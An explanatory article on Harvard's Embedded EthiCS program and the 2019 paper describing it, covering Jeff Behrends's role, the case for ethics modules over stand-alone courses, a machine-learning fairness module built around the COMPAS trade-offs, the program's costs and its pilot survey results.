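# Jeff Behrends and the 2019 paper "Embedded EthiCS: Integrating Ethics Across CS Education"

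## What is Embedded EthiCS, and what was Jeff Behrends's part in it?

Embedded EthiCS is a Harvard University program that brings philosophers into computer science courses to teach short lessons in ethics. It began in 2017, and the "CS" in its name stands for computer science. In August 2019, seven Harvard authors described it in *Embedded EthiCS*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. They proposed that departments teach ethical reasoning within existing technical courses, through short, repeated lessons that philosophers and computer scientists plan together. They hoped for habituation, meaning that students would come to consider ethics as a matter of course while doing technical work.

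Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) listed their departments in the preprint of *Embedded EthiCS*. Four of the seven authors were in philosophy: David Gray Grant, Kate Vredenburgh, Jeff Behrends and Alison Simmons. Barbara Grosz and Jim Waldo were in computer science, and Lily Hu was in applied mathematics. The authors did not say who wrote what, so the paper's claims belong to all seven.

The program's basic unit is the module, which consists of one or two class meetings on an ethical issue that the course's technical material raises, usually with an assignment. In a course on networks, for instance, the module was about whether Facebook had a duty to suppress fake news. An Embedded EthiCS teaching assistant, who is an advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy, designs and teaches each module with the course's professor.

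In lower case, "embedded ethics" means the general approach, at any university, of teaching ethics inside existing technical courses. Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous that Behrends co-signed, distinguish it from both a separate ethics course and a distinct ethics unit within a technical course. The second distinction is a little unclear, since a module also takes up a class period or two of its own. It seems to depend on how closely the ethics fits the technical work. In their example, a machine learning module at Northeastern University, students weighed philosophical accounts of fairness against one another and then turned to the trade-offs between mathematical measures of fairness. A general lecture on professional conduct in the same course would presumably not count as embedded ethics.

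### Two electives with too many applicants

The program grew out of two elective courses. Grosz, who had worked on artificial intelligence since 1973, taught an introductory course on it from 1987 to 2001 and revived it in 2013 and 2014. By then companies were using AI systems, and according to Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* (2019), she saw a chance to teach the design of such systems together with the ethical problems they raise. In fall 2015 she opened a new course, "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges". She looked for co-teachers among Harvard's philosophers, and Behrends became one of the co-teachers.

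The course combined AI and ethics throughout. It usually had four parts, each on one area of AI. In the part on planning and decision-making, students read about Markov decision processes (a mathematical model of choosing actions step by step when outcomes are uncertain) and reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards). They also read an introduction to virtue ethics, then discussed how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid a collision. For homework, they studied a learning method empirically and wrote an analysis, supported by argument, of a machine making decisions in medicine, law or policing. Final projects had to address both AI and ethics. Two students built a personalised running coach that processed natural language, and their report covered the privacy of exercise data and the possible health effects of training with the coach.

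In the other elective, "Privacy and Technology", students examined whether particular technologies really threatened privacy and, if so, whether to change the technology or the law. They recorded the location of every surveillance camera on campus. For final projects, some tried to identify people in supposedly anonymized public data sets.

Both courses were small and chose students through an application that took some work. Grosz and colleagues report that each course admitted 24 to 36 students and drew 140 to 150 applicants in recent years. Other accounts of Grosz's course give slightly different figures. Harvard Magazine reported more than 140 applicants for 25 places in the second year, while Karoff (2019), in *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, an article for Harvard's engineering school, reported 140 for 30. All these figures imply roughly four to six applicants per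 place.

The authors cite this demand as their reason for creating the program. It is good evidence that many Harvard students wanted a course of this kind, but weaker evidence of demand for modules, because students who encounter a module in a programming course haven't chosen to study ethics the way those competing for a place in an ethics-heavy seminar have.

### From four courses to a standing program

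More seminars would have required teachers from two departments at once. Grosz's colleagues in computer science liked the idea of teaching ethics but, she told Karoff, lacked the expertise to do it themselves. She took the problem to Simmons, a professor of philosophy, and they founded Embedded EthiCS in 2017. Simmons later told Lattman, for *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, that the university could not mount a full set of team-taught seminars and that modules were a way to reach more students. An appendix to the preprint similarly describes the program as aiming, to some extent, at the depth of the two electives "in a distributed manner".

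The teachers had also noticed in class that even committed students lost sight of ethics once they were absorbed in a technical design task. This observation shaped the case against relying on separate courses.

The three-semester pilot began in spring 2017, when one doctoral student wrote modules for four courses: an introductory survey of great ideas in computer science, and courses on networks, data science and human-computer interaction. In 2017–18, two doctoral students added ten courses and repeated three of the original four. Harvard Magazine counted five courses that fall and eight in the spring. The pilot's 14 courses ranged from introductory programming to graduate seminars, and the ethical questions ranged from electronic privacy to robots and work.

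Nine courses took part in fall 2018, including the program's first in theoretical computer science beyond data analysis and networks. A postdoctoral fellow now led weekly meetings of the teaching assistants and coordinated their modules, which made the program less dependent on the energy of one or two students. In December, the Harvard Philosophy Department announced 12 more courses for the spring and a website with several modules that anyone could use for free (*Embedded EthiCS launches new website*, 2018).

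Karoff reported that by January 2019, experts from more than 20 institutions had come to Harvard for a workshop on fitting ethics into computer science curricula. Mary Gray of Microsoft Research helped convene the workshop.

The preprint appeared in August 2018, a year before the journal version. It used the term "mini-modules" for the lessons and "one-shot" courses for the rival approach. The published article dropped both terms, added "distributed pedagogy" for spreading ethics over many courses, and described more of the modules. The pilot results stayed the same.

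### Behrends's part

Behrends taught with Grosz, co-wrote the paper, presented the program in public and later helped run it. He was not a founder. Harvard has consistently credited Grosz and Simmons with that role in its accounts, and Behrends arrived at the university only in 2016, after Grosz had launched her course.

Behrends took his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and taught for three years at Illinois State University before moving to Harvard. The Harvard Philosophy Department's *Jeff Behrends* page lists two current interests. One is metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, including the nature of practical reasons, or what it is for a consideration to count in favour of doing something. The other is the applied ethics of computing, especially the design and use of AI. According to the *Jeff Behrends* page of Harvard's Edmond and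 Lily Safra Center for Ethics, he was the center's first Ethics and Technology Fellow in 2018–19, the academic year that ended shortly before the article appeared. He was co-director of Embedded EthiCS by December 2021, when the Harvard Philosophy Department used that title for him in *Recording Now Available* (2021), a notice about a panel on ethical reasoning for computer scientists. He has since left that post and is now a faculty adviser to the program.

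Behrends has made few statements of his own about Embedded EthiCS. He told Karoff that success, "in our dream world", would mean better-informed policymakers and new kinds of company that build ethics into every stage of design and into their leadership. He offered this as a hope, and no module could achieve it by itself.

He also told Karoff that teaching with Grosz had shown him more harmony between philosophy and computer science than one might expect, which bears on whether the arrangement can work. He said that students new to philosophy found it was not arcane or cut off from other ways of thinking, and that many who liked computer science also liked philosophy's methods, because both require rigour and involve similar ways of solving problems.

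In the same article, Grosz stressed a difference. Computer scientists expect to prove an answer correct or an algorithm efficient, and she called it a challenging shift for them to face questions where different values support different conclusions. Her remark is compatible with Behrends's, since he was talking about how one argues and she about what the argument yields. But "Embedded EthiCS" gives more support to her emphasis. It lists the two disciplines' differing methods and vocabularies among the barriers encountered, and reports that students used to problem sets with one right answer often had trouble when several were acceptable. Behrends's remark may also reflect whom he had been teaching, since the students in the elective had applied for their seats and probably had some affinity for philosophy.

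Behrends also presented the Embedded EthiCS approach outside Harvard, in a Toronto talk titled *Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Behrends, 2019). He and Grosz discussed the article in a video from *Communications of the ACM* (CACM).

### Trolley cases and self-driving cars

Behrends's research from the same period shows what he thinks philosophers need to know about a technology before they make moral judgements about it. He and John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern, examined the best-known question in the ethics of self-driving cars, which is what a car should do when it cannot avoid hurting someone. Many people had approached it through trolley cases, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. The usual method was to decide the right choice in the imagined case and program the car to match.

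In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends argued that this rests on a misunderstanding of how engineers make such cars. The cars depend on machine learning, in which a programmer supplies examples of good and bad outputs and an algorithm derives a rule from them. Programmers don't write a separate instruction for each emergency. A designer who wants particular behaviour in a crash has to train the car for it, and that training can change how the car drives the rest of the time.

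They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half the training examples to be accidents. The other replies that accidents are rare, and that training so heavily on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even cause more accidents. If the second programmer is right, the design that saves the most lives overall may produce a car that, in a few rare cases, veers into five people instead of one. The programmers would still be applying the principle behind the trolley case, but to the decision they actually face, which is how to design for every situation the car will meet.

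Basl and Behrends do not endorse any training method or moral principle, and they reject the common complaint that thought experiments are too unrealistic to be useful. The strength of their argument depends on the engineering fact that behaviour in emergencies is hard to adjust separately from behaviour in normal traffic. They illustrate this with an invented dispute but do not measure it. If a manufacturer could add an emergency routine without changing anything else, the old trolley question would return in roughly its original form.

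In *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles*, Behrends and Basl (2022) extended the point to machine learning in general and complained that much ethical writing about AI takes too little account of how the technology works. The earlier essay ends with the hope that ethicists and the designers of autonomous vehicles will work together more closely. Embedded EthiCS sets up a similar working relationship in the classroom, and the philosopher has to learn some of the engineering before the class meets.

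### The program today

By 2025 Embedded EthiCS was an established part of Harvard's computer science curriculum. Basl and colleagues reported that it typically runs modules in 24 courses a year, had recently employed as many as four full-time philosophy postdocs, and has a permanent director who is also a lecturer in philosophy. The program had modules in nine courses in fall 2018 and planned them for 12 the following spring, 21 in all, so the number of courses has grown only slightly. The larger change is that a staff now does the work that one or two doctoral students used to do.

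Matthew Kopec, the program's director, recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) that Grosz and Simmons once had to work hard to persuade computer science colleagues to give up class time. By November 2025, professors were asking for more modules than the program could teach. Kopec attributed the surge in demand to ChatGPT.

The number of staff probably limits how many courses the program can cover. The 2019 paper estimated that one teaching assistant could handle three or four courses a term. At three courses each per term, four assistants could cover 24 a year. The posts are also insecure. The Harvard Philosophy Department's notice for 2025–26, *Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellowship in Philosophy*, advertised three fellowships of at most three years, with half of each fellow's time for research, and even the first year was subject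 to funding.

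## Why did the authors not settle for a stand-alone ethics course?

When the program began, Harvard already had two popular stand-alone courses, meaning separate courses on computing and ethics, and it could have tried to add more. In *Embedded EthiCS* and in remarks to the press, the authors gave five reasons for putting ethics into existing courses instead:

- Even committed students lost sight of ethics once a design task absorbed them.
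- Most computer science courses contain material that could raise an ethical issue.
- Modules repeated across the curriculum should have a "compounding effect".
- A separate course can suggest that ethics is not part of a computer scientist's job.
- Computing faculty are reluctant to teach ethics on their own.

Not all of these reasons count against a separate course. The reluctance of computing faculty, for instance, is a reason to bring in philosophers, but a philosopher could just as well teach a whole course. The reluctance seems real. David Parkes, who teaches algorithmic economics at Harvard, told Karoff that without the program he would have struggled to come up with the right ethical questions.

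### What the authors saw in class

The observation about design tasks comes from the two electives, and the authors give no numbers for it. Those courses already combined ethics with technical work, so separate teaching cannot explain why the students forgot about ethics. The observation could even count against modules, because if a whole semester of combined teaching did not keep students thinking about ethics, one or two class meetings seem unlikely to.

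The authors' answer is habituation. The students they describe had the commitment but failed to think of ethics at the right moment, and practice in many different courses might help with that. Grosz told Karoff of a fantasy in which a question about the ethical implications flashes up whenever a computer scientist logs on to write an algorithm. A separate course, however good, stops providing reminders when the semester ends. The argument for repetition is sensible, but the authors presented habituation as a hypothesis and conceded that no single course with a module would produce ethically minded designers.

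Repeating ethics modules across a curriculum requires enough courses that raise ethical questions. The philosophers found material in every course of the pilot, and the program later built a module for applied algebra, a less obvious candidate. That makes embedding possible, though not necessarily preferable. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025) describes a growing recognition among educators that students need "consistent opportunities" throughout their education to develop skills in responsible computing. But their agreement is not evidence that repeated modules work better than a stand-alone course.

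Simmons told Karoff that separate ethics courses "can be great" but can lead students to think of ethics as something for after their "real" computer science work. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues have met this attitude at Northeastern. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, they report that many of their students believe moral concerns arise only after the designer's work is done, or that compliance boards should deal with them. Neither Simmons nor the Northeastern team shows that separate courses cause the attitude, and students could pick it up just as easily from a degree with no ethics in it.

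Students can also get this message from a module if the course treats it as a guest visit. The authors called each session an "ethics guest lecture" on the pilot's survey form, which appears in the preprint of *Embedded EthiCS*. The professor described a module that Lattman attended in 2023 as "a kind of post-exam treat", and about 50 of nearly 200 students came.

### The harsher wording of the preprint

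The authors were blunter about stand-alone courses in their 2018 preprint than in the journal article. They contrasted habituation with approaches that "interrupt" a student's technical studies with "a one-off course on ethics". They also stressed that students should learn to reason about ethics while learning to code, "not as a separate endeavor". The journal article omits these phrases. It also credits earlier teachers with having integrated ethics into introductory courses on programming, AI and human-computer interaction.

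The complaint about interruption was probably worth dropping, since a module also interrupts a technical course. Students may not mind that interruption. Salil Vadhan, a Harvard computer scientist whose course included a module, told Lattman that students generally welcomed the break from technical material.

The published *Embedded EthiCS* is, however, firmer in one respect: it refers to the "shortcomings" of stand-alone courses, where the preprint mentioned "issues" that several studies had raised. Both versions cite the same two works in support, a sociologist's survey of engineering students and a workshop summary, neither of which tested one format against the other.

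### The two works behind the criticism

The sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students through college to see whether they became more or less concerned with public welfare. In *Trained to Disengage?*, an early conference paper from the project, Cech (2010) reported on 245 students who entered engineering programs in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. They answered web surveys each year for four years. Cech asked how much they valued things like understanding the consequences of technology, and how much their programs emphasized ethical and social issues, policy and a broad education.

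The students' concern fell between the first and third years. On a five-point scale, their average rating for understanding the consequences of technology dropped from 4.39 to 3.94, although their rating for professional and ethical responsibilities slipped only from 4.31 to 4.19. In the third year, they rated their programs' emphasis on ethical and social issues at 2.95 out of 4, compared with 3.76 for foundations in mathematics and science.

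The Harvard authors cite Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). She surveyed more than 300 students for it, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014). She again found that concern for public welfare declined significantly, and that students' commitments were related to what their programs emphasised. She did not compare students who had taken a separate ethics course with students who had studied ethics in technical courses.

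The 2010 paper calls the link between emphasis and belief causal, which is a strong claim to base on a survey in which students rated their own programs. Students who had stopped caring about public welfare may have noticed less of what their teachers said about it.

Cech's work still bears on Embedded EthiCS, because if a program's emphases shape its students' values, raising ethics in many technical courses may do some good. In slides based on the article, Cech recommends putting ethics into "purely technical" courses, though her survey did not test this advice. A summary of *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* reports a less encouraging result. The four schools differed in how strongly they emphasised ethics and related concerns, but their students' beliefs differed little, and the two schools with innovative teaching had much the same outcomes as the more traditional ones.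 A department might therefore change its emphasis without changing its students' beliefs.

The other citation is to the National Academy of Engineering's *Ethics Education and Scientific and Engineering Research* (2009), edited by Rachelle Hollander and Carol Arenberg. It summarises the presentations and discussions at a two-day workshop in August 2008, so it has no experimental findings of its own. The academy describes the workshop as covering ethics education for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows in science and engineering, including models for effective programs and ways to assess them. Its background was training researchers in responsible conduct. Lessons from that setting may also apply to undergraduates who will go on to build software, but someone would have to show that they do.

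The two citations therefore support a worry about technical education in general more than a conclusion about separate courses. Educators in other sciences had compared separate and embedded ethics teaching by 2013, and their results did not favour embedding. The Harvard authors acknowledged in *Embedded EthiCS* that they still needed to compare their approach with others.

### Better teaching or wider reach?

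The case for modules is stronger on how many students they reach than on how well they teach. Simmons told Lattman that modules were a "scalable" alternative to team-taught seminars, which is a reason to choose them even if seminars teach better. Each of the two electives took at most 36 students, while the course that Lattman attended enrolled nearly 200, so a philosopher who visits it once can in principle reach as many people as five or six full seminars. The separate claim that modules teach better depends on habituation.

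Basl and colleagues, including Behrends, also rely mainly on practical arguments in their 2025 post. A university may have more computer science majors than its philosophers can teach in separate courses, especially since the teachers need enough technical competence to connect the ethics to the work. Even with enough teachers, the required curriculum may be too packed for another course. Modules take up much less of a student's timetable. They do less to solve the shortage of teachers, because each one still needs somebody who understands both subjects, and Basl and colleagues admit that good modules can be hard to create.

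The post also argues that most areas of computing lack what it calls an "ethics ecosystem", a body of norms and policies that guides practitioners through day-to-day ethical issues. Medicine, law and some branches of engineering, such as aviation, have one. Many computer scientists would like a procedure for deciding which mathematical measure of fairness to use in a given case, for example, but they understand why they are unlikely to get one soon. Students will have to reason through such questions themselves, which philosophers can teach them to do.

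This is a good argument for teaching philosophy to computing students, but not for choosing modules over courses. It may even be an argument for a longer course, since people with no established rules to follow have more to work out.

Kopec and colleagues give the fullest version of the practical case, in which the obstacles reinforce one another. Universities leave dedicated ethics courses out of an already full curriculum, so they often lack specialists who could teach them. Computer scientists may not have the training to teach ethics, and many would rather not. Students, perhaps sensing this, often find required ethics courses annoying or irrelevant. Short modules taught by enthusiastic specialists would avoid much of this trouble. However, before presenting their own results, Kopec and colleagues call this argument compelling but "merely theoretical at this point".

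### What a full course can do

Kopec and colleagues most sharply criticize one-off courses with no connection to the rest of the curriculum. But a separate course can still integrate ethics with technology. Goetze (2023) draws this distinction in *Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education*, which classifies projects by how far they integrate the disciplines, from multidisciplinary through interdisciplinary to transdisciplinary. The scale applies to both dedicated courses and embedded modules, so choosing modules does not determine how well ethics and computing are integrated. Goetze argues that computer ethics education should be at least interdisciplinary.

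By this standard, Harvard's own electives support the case for a full course. An appendix to the preprint presents them as examples of "a more extensive integration" of ethics with computer science. Early in the course on intelligent systems, students met three broad approaches to ethical theory. They then learned that careful ethical thinking is not a matter of applying each theory in turn to a case, and that the theories are useful partly because they help people notice features that may matter. One student wrote a long ethical analysis of news recommender systems and proposed several designs for dealing with fake news. Students in the networks module also studied fake news, but they had only a class meeting or two and a short essay for it.

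Some complaints about modules come from this lack of time. The philosopher whose class Lattman attended spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible", and Lattman left without knowing what to do if a manager asked for a harmful algorithm. Amy Zhou, a student who enjoyed the modules she attended, was also taking a full philosophy course on the ethics of computing. She told Lattman that a strong philosophical framework helped with complex issues, but that much of what the class discussed was hard to translate into programming. A module in a technical course ought to make that translation easier.

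Other computing educators chose a stand-alone course. Reich, Sahami and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Computer Ethics*, presented one at Stanford with instructors from philosophy, political science and computer science. Their aim was close to Harvard's. Lesiv (2018), in *CS + Ethics*, an opinion piece in the Stanford Daily, credited the team with trying to change a Silicon Valley attitude that dismissed ethics as a hindrance. Including political science is an advantage because some problems with technology call for a law or a regulator, and a philosopher and a computer scientist may not know much about either. Computing educators at the University of Washington built a whole course around discussion and first taught it in winter 2020, according to the university's *Pedagogy* page.

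Around the time the Harvard article appeared, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2019) observed in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* that universities were offering more stand-alone ethics classes, even as calls grew to teach ethics across the computer science curriculum.

Northeastern combines a stand-alone course with embedded modules. Basl and colleagues report that students there take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before any modules, and that the modules share a single framework called values analysis in design. A philosopher who visits a machine learning class can therefore build on ideas the students already have. Harvard has no required core course and no single framework, so its philosophers have to introduce more of the theory as they go. Northeastern's arrangement also partly answers Simmons's objection, since students who meet ethics again in their technical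 courses have less reason to think of it as an afterthought. But it requires fitting another course into a curriculum that is already full.

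## How is an ethics module built into a technical course?

At Harvard, a philosopher fits each ethics module to what a particular class is learning. According to Karoff, the philosopher and the professor begin by going through the course material together and picking an ethically rich topic that arises from it. *Embedded EthiCS* recommends doing this before the semester starts, to give the philosopher time to learn the technical content. It also reports that modules work best on issues students already care about, such as privacy.

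With help from colleagues, the philosopher then chooses readings and writes a case study, class activities and an assignment. According to Grosz's 2023 slides, also titled *Embedded EthiCS*, philosophers and computer scientists meet weekly in a "teaching lab" to develop modules.

The authors want students to learn to identify ethical problems in the development and use of computing technologies, preferably in advance, to reason about those problems, alone and with others, using concepts from moral philosophy, and to communicate their conclusions effectively. A lecture would give students little practice in these skills, so the philosopher breaks up the one or two class meetings with short exercises. In a module on designing for people with disabilities, groups of students played software developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website, even if they might have to do the work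 in their own time.

The professor should attend the module and take part. In a systems programming module that Harvard Embedded EthiCS (2023) describes, the professor explained the shift from ASCII, an early character code, to Unicode, which covers far more of the world's writing systems. The philosopher then led the discussion. The authors also want the assignment to count towards the course grade, even if only slightly, and the professor to mention ethics at other points in the term. They think students judge from these things whether the professor takes ethics seriously.

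That is plausible, but the authors did not compare modules with and without a professor present. Teachers at Northeastern later questioned how much faculty involvement a module needs. Kopec, the Harvard program's director, told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that the approach depends on professors' willingness to work on case studies and to continue the discussion beyond one lecture.

Some classes are too big for this format. In CS50, Harvard's popular introductory course, philosophers and the teaching team put short explanations and questions into the problem sets instead. According to the Harvard Gazette, students working on a problem set about recovering lost data were asked to describe a case in which doing so might violate someone's privacy.

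### The machine learning module

Kate Vredenburgh, one of the paper's authors, wrote a module on discrimination for Finale Doshi-Velez's introductory machine learning course. The module began with theories of what makes discrimination wrong. The authors cite the first chapter of Hellman's *When is discrimination wrong?* (2008) for an overview of these theories. Hellman argues that distinguishing among people by their traits is wrong when it demeans any of them. On that view, a company could discriminate wrongly even if no one there is prejudiced.

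Students then considered a major retailer whose algorithm predicts which applicants will do well in sales jobs. The algorithm recommends fewer African-American applicants than white ones. The retailer has a sound business reason for its procedure, but the procedure is also a product of historical injustice.

The case draws on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Barocas and Selbst (2014), which explains why such algorithms are hard to regulate under American employment law. The law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race, while disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another. If nobody at the company intended to discriminate, a rejected applicant's best option is to claim disparate impact. But the company can defend a practice that predicts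 job performance as a business necessity, and data mining is designed to find predictive patterns.

The class judged the retailer by two types of theory. Anti-classification theories object to decisions that take protected attributes into account. Anti-subordination theories object to practices that keep a disadvantaged group in a lower social position. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, explain that the anti-subordination principle can support using race or gender to correct historical inequality, even though a strict anti-classification rule would forbid doing so.

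If the retailer's algorithm has no information about race, a simple anti-classification theory gives little reason to object to it, but an anti-subordination theory gives a strong one, because the algorithm passes the effects of past injustice on to new applicants. Even under anti-classification, deleting race from the data may not be enough, since other information can stand in for it. In a passage quoted on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Barocas and Selbst warn that in some contexts data miners will "never be able to disentangle legitimate and proscribed criteria".

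The students next used the two types of theory to discuss COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same proportion of defendants rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

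ProPublica and Northpointe both had their facts right but were using different tests of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both the unequal error rates and the equal reliability.

### Why the two tests conflict

A predictor can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 50 would succeed at the job, but in group B only 20 would, perhaps because of unequal schooling. In each group, the employer's predictor picks 80% of the people who would succeed, and 80% of the people it picks do succeed.

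| Illustration | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would succeed | 50 | 20 |
| Would fail | 50 | 80 |
| Picks who succeed | 40 | 16 |
| Picks who fail | 10 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The predictor is fair by Northpointe's test, since its picks are equally reliable in both groups. But it is unfair by ProPublica's test, because an applicant who would fail has a 20% chance of getting the job in group A and a 5% chance in group B. This difference favours group A because a false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, whereas a false positive from COMPAS can lead to a defendant losing their liberty.

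The employer could pass ProPublica's test, equal false-positive rates, by accepting 16 unsuitable applicants from group B instead of 4. But then only 16 of the 32 applicants accepted from group B would succeed, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A, which would fail Northpointe's test.

Chouldechova gives the formula behind this. Let *p* be the proportion of a group who would succeed (or, with COMPAS, reoffend). PPV, or positive predictive value, is the proportion of the predictor's picks that are correct. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the proportion of people it should have picked but missed. The false-positive rate, FPR, is then:

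$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

In the example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups, so the difference in false positives comes entirely from *p*. When *p* differs between two groups, a predictor with equal PPV in both cannot also have equal false-positive and false-negative rates unless its positive predictions are always correct. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

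The module itself used a theorem from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns probability scores, where the example above has only yes-or-no picks. It has three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: if a method gives some people in a group a 70% chance of reoffending, about 70% of them should reoffend, and likewise for every other score and group.
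- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate, which is the proportion of people who reoffend. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

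Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms, so returning the decision to a judge would not avoid the problem. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and computer science students who have proved the theorem still need a way to choose which condition to give up.

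Calibration seems to suit the legal theory of anti-classification, because a judge with well-calibrated scores has no statistical reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Equal error rates seem to suit the theory of anti-subordination, because wrong high-risk ratings add to the burdens of an already disadvantaged group. But this pairing is open to dispute, because Keswani and Celis argue that popular technical methods of achieving fairness essentially follow anti-classification, and they count equal error rates among the usual aims of those methods.

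For the assignment, students worked on a problem that software engineers at the Department of Labor might face. They had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce disparate impact and produce socially good outcomes in the labour market, and then defend their choices. The defence matters because, whenever base rates differ, somebody can object to even a well-designed algorithm as unfair.

### Other modules and later versions

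Other modules needed less mathematics. In the networks module on fake news, students weighed John Stuart Mill's objections to censorship against a newspaper's argument that Facebook had to protect democracy. In a programming languages course, students learned to verify that a program meets its design specifications, then considered what ethical specifications it should meet.

By March 2020, Explore AI Ethics listed 15 Harvard modules by four philosophers, none of them Behrends. Vredenburgh had written five of the modules.

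Later philosophers rewrote the machine learning module. Harvard Embedded EthiCS's *Machine Learning, Policing, and Discrimination* (2023) records a 2019–20 version about policing. Lyndal Grant describes the spring 2021 version in detail in *Discrimination* (2023). In that version, students discussed whether Google could fairly consider the age at which engineers began programming when hiring them, assuming that early starters do better and that boys tend to start earlier. Pope records a 2022–23 version in *Bias in Machine Learning Design* (2024).

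They also considered a workplace so hostile to minority employees that they perform worse there. A recruiting tool might predict this accurately, but rejecting minority applicants for a problem the employer caused would seem unfair. The example is useful because students may assume that a tool discriminates only if its predictions are inaccurate.

The 2021 assignment was less technical than Vredenburgh's. Students read about where Amazon offered same-day delivery and wrote a paragraph or two on each of two questions, but did not design an algorithm. A 2019–20 data science module was more technical. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Recidivism Prediction*, Spradley (2023) had students build three models from ProPublica's data, leaving out race and related variables in different ways, and compare the false-positive rates for different racial groups. This brings the ethics much closer to what students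 do in the rest of the course.

A module also depends on what students remember. Spradley assumed that students who had recently studied calibration and false positives would need no review, but some could not readily apply those ideas to a new discussion of fairness. Spradley planned to spend longer on them next time.

### What a module costs

The philosopher does most of the work on a module. "Embedded EthiCS: Integrating Ethics Across CS Education" estimates that the professor spends about three hours on each one, though it is unclear whether this includes the class meeting. The philosopher spends 14 to 20 hours a week preparing and teaching three or four modules. If the lower figure is for three modules and the higher for four, that is 60 to 65 hours per module over a 13-week term.

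The authors say that how many modules a philosopher can handle depends on how much material already exists. The machine learning module was rewritten repeatedly, which suggests that a repository saves less work than hoped, at least when a new philosopher takes over or the technology changes.

At this rate, Harvard's 24 courses a year need three or four philosophers, not counting the program's director. The work takes each philosopher 14 to 20 hours a week, a little under half of a normal working week, which leaves time for the research half of the fellowship.

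Each module takes fairly little of a philosopher's time per student. Grosz's slides list 125 modules and 9,500 students by spring 2023, an average of 76 students per module if the total counts students once for each module they attended. At 60 to 65 hours per module, that is less than an hour per student.

Finding the philosophers is harder. Behrends and his co-authors thought it impractical to rely on doctoral students from one philosophy department, because the department needs them to teach its own courses and the students need that experience. Harvard therefore added postdocs, who cost money and need someone senior to train them. Computer science and philosophy also belong to different divisions of the university, which complicates funding and recruitment. Northeastern's arrangement is more secure, because its two departments jointly hired two permanent teachers, whose work on modules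 counts in place of a standard course. At some other universities, according to Basl and colleagues, an ethics expert helps write the material and the computer science staff teach it.

Like the computer scientists, the philosophers lacked confidence, in their case about their technical knowledge. The authors found that philosophers need less technical knowledge than many of them expect, though they still need time and support to acquire it. Planning a module together reassured both groups and helped the philosophers see which of their terms a computer science class would not understand. To help students who were uncomfortable without a single right answer, the philosophers discussed why some ethical problems are controversial and demonstrated how to reason about them before asking the class to try.

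### The pilot survey

After each module in the pilot, the authors asked students to complete a short survey. The preprint of *Embedded EthiCS* gives results for ten course offerings, covering nine of the 14 pilot courses but not the machine learning course. Students rated five statements on a seven-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The averages below give each offering equal weight.

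| Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session was interesting | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| It was relevant to me | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| It helped me think more clearly about the moral issues | 60% | 100% | 82% |
| It increased my interest in those issues | 72% | 100% | 85% |
| I would like to learn more ethics in future computer science courses | 73% | 100% | 85% |

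Most students liked the modules. But on average, students agreed least with the statement about thinking more clearly, which is the closest to what the program is trying to teach. Agreement with it was below 80% in four of the ten offerings.

The authors' written summary omits that statement and is slightly more favourable than their table. They report that over 80% of students in all courses found the sessions interesting, but in the introductory AI course exactly 80% did. They also report that more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in future courses in all but two classes, but the table shows three offerings below that level, at 73%, 74% and 76%. They may have counted differently, since two of the three courses ran twice. The journal article repeats both claims alongside its own chart of the results.

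These discrepancies are small, and the number of responses matters more. The authors do not say how many students answered in each course, or whether "somewhat agree" counted as agreement. In the AI course, every percentage is a multiple of 20, as it would be if only five students had responded. In that case, the 60% who said the module helped them think more clearly would be three students.

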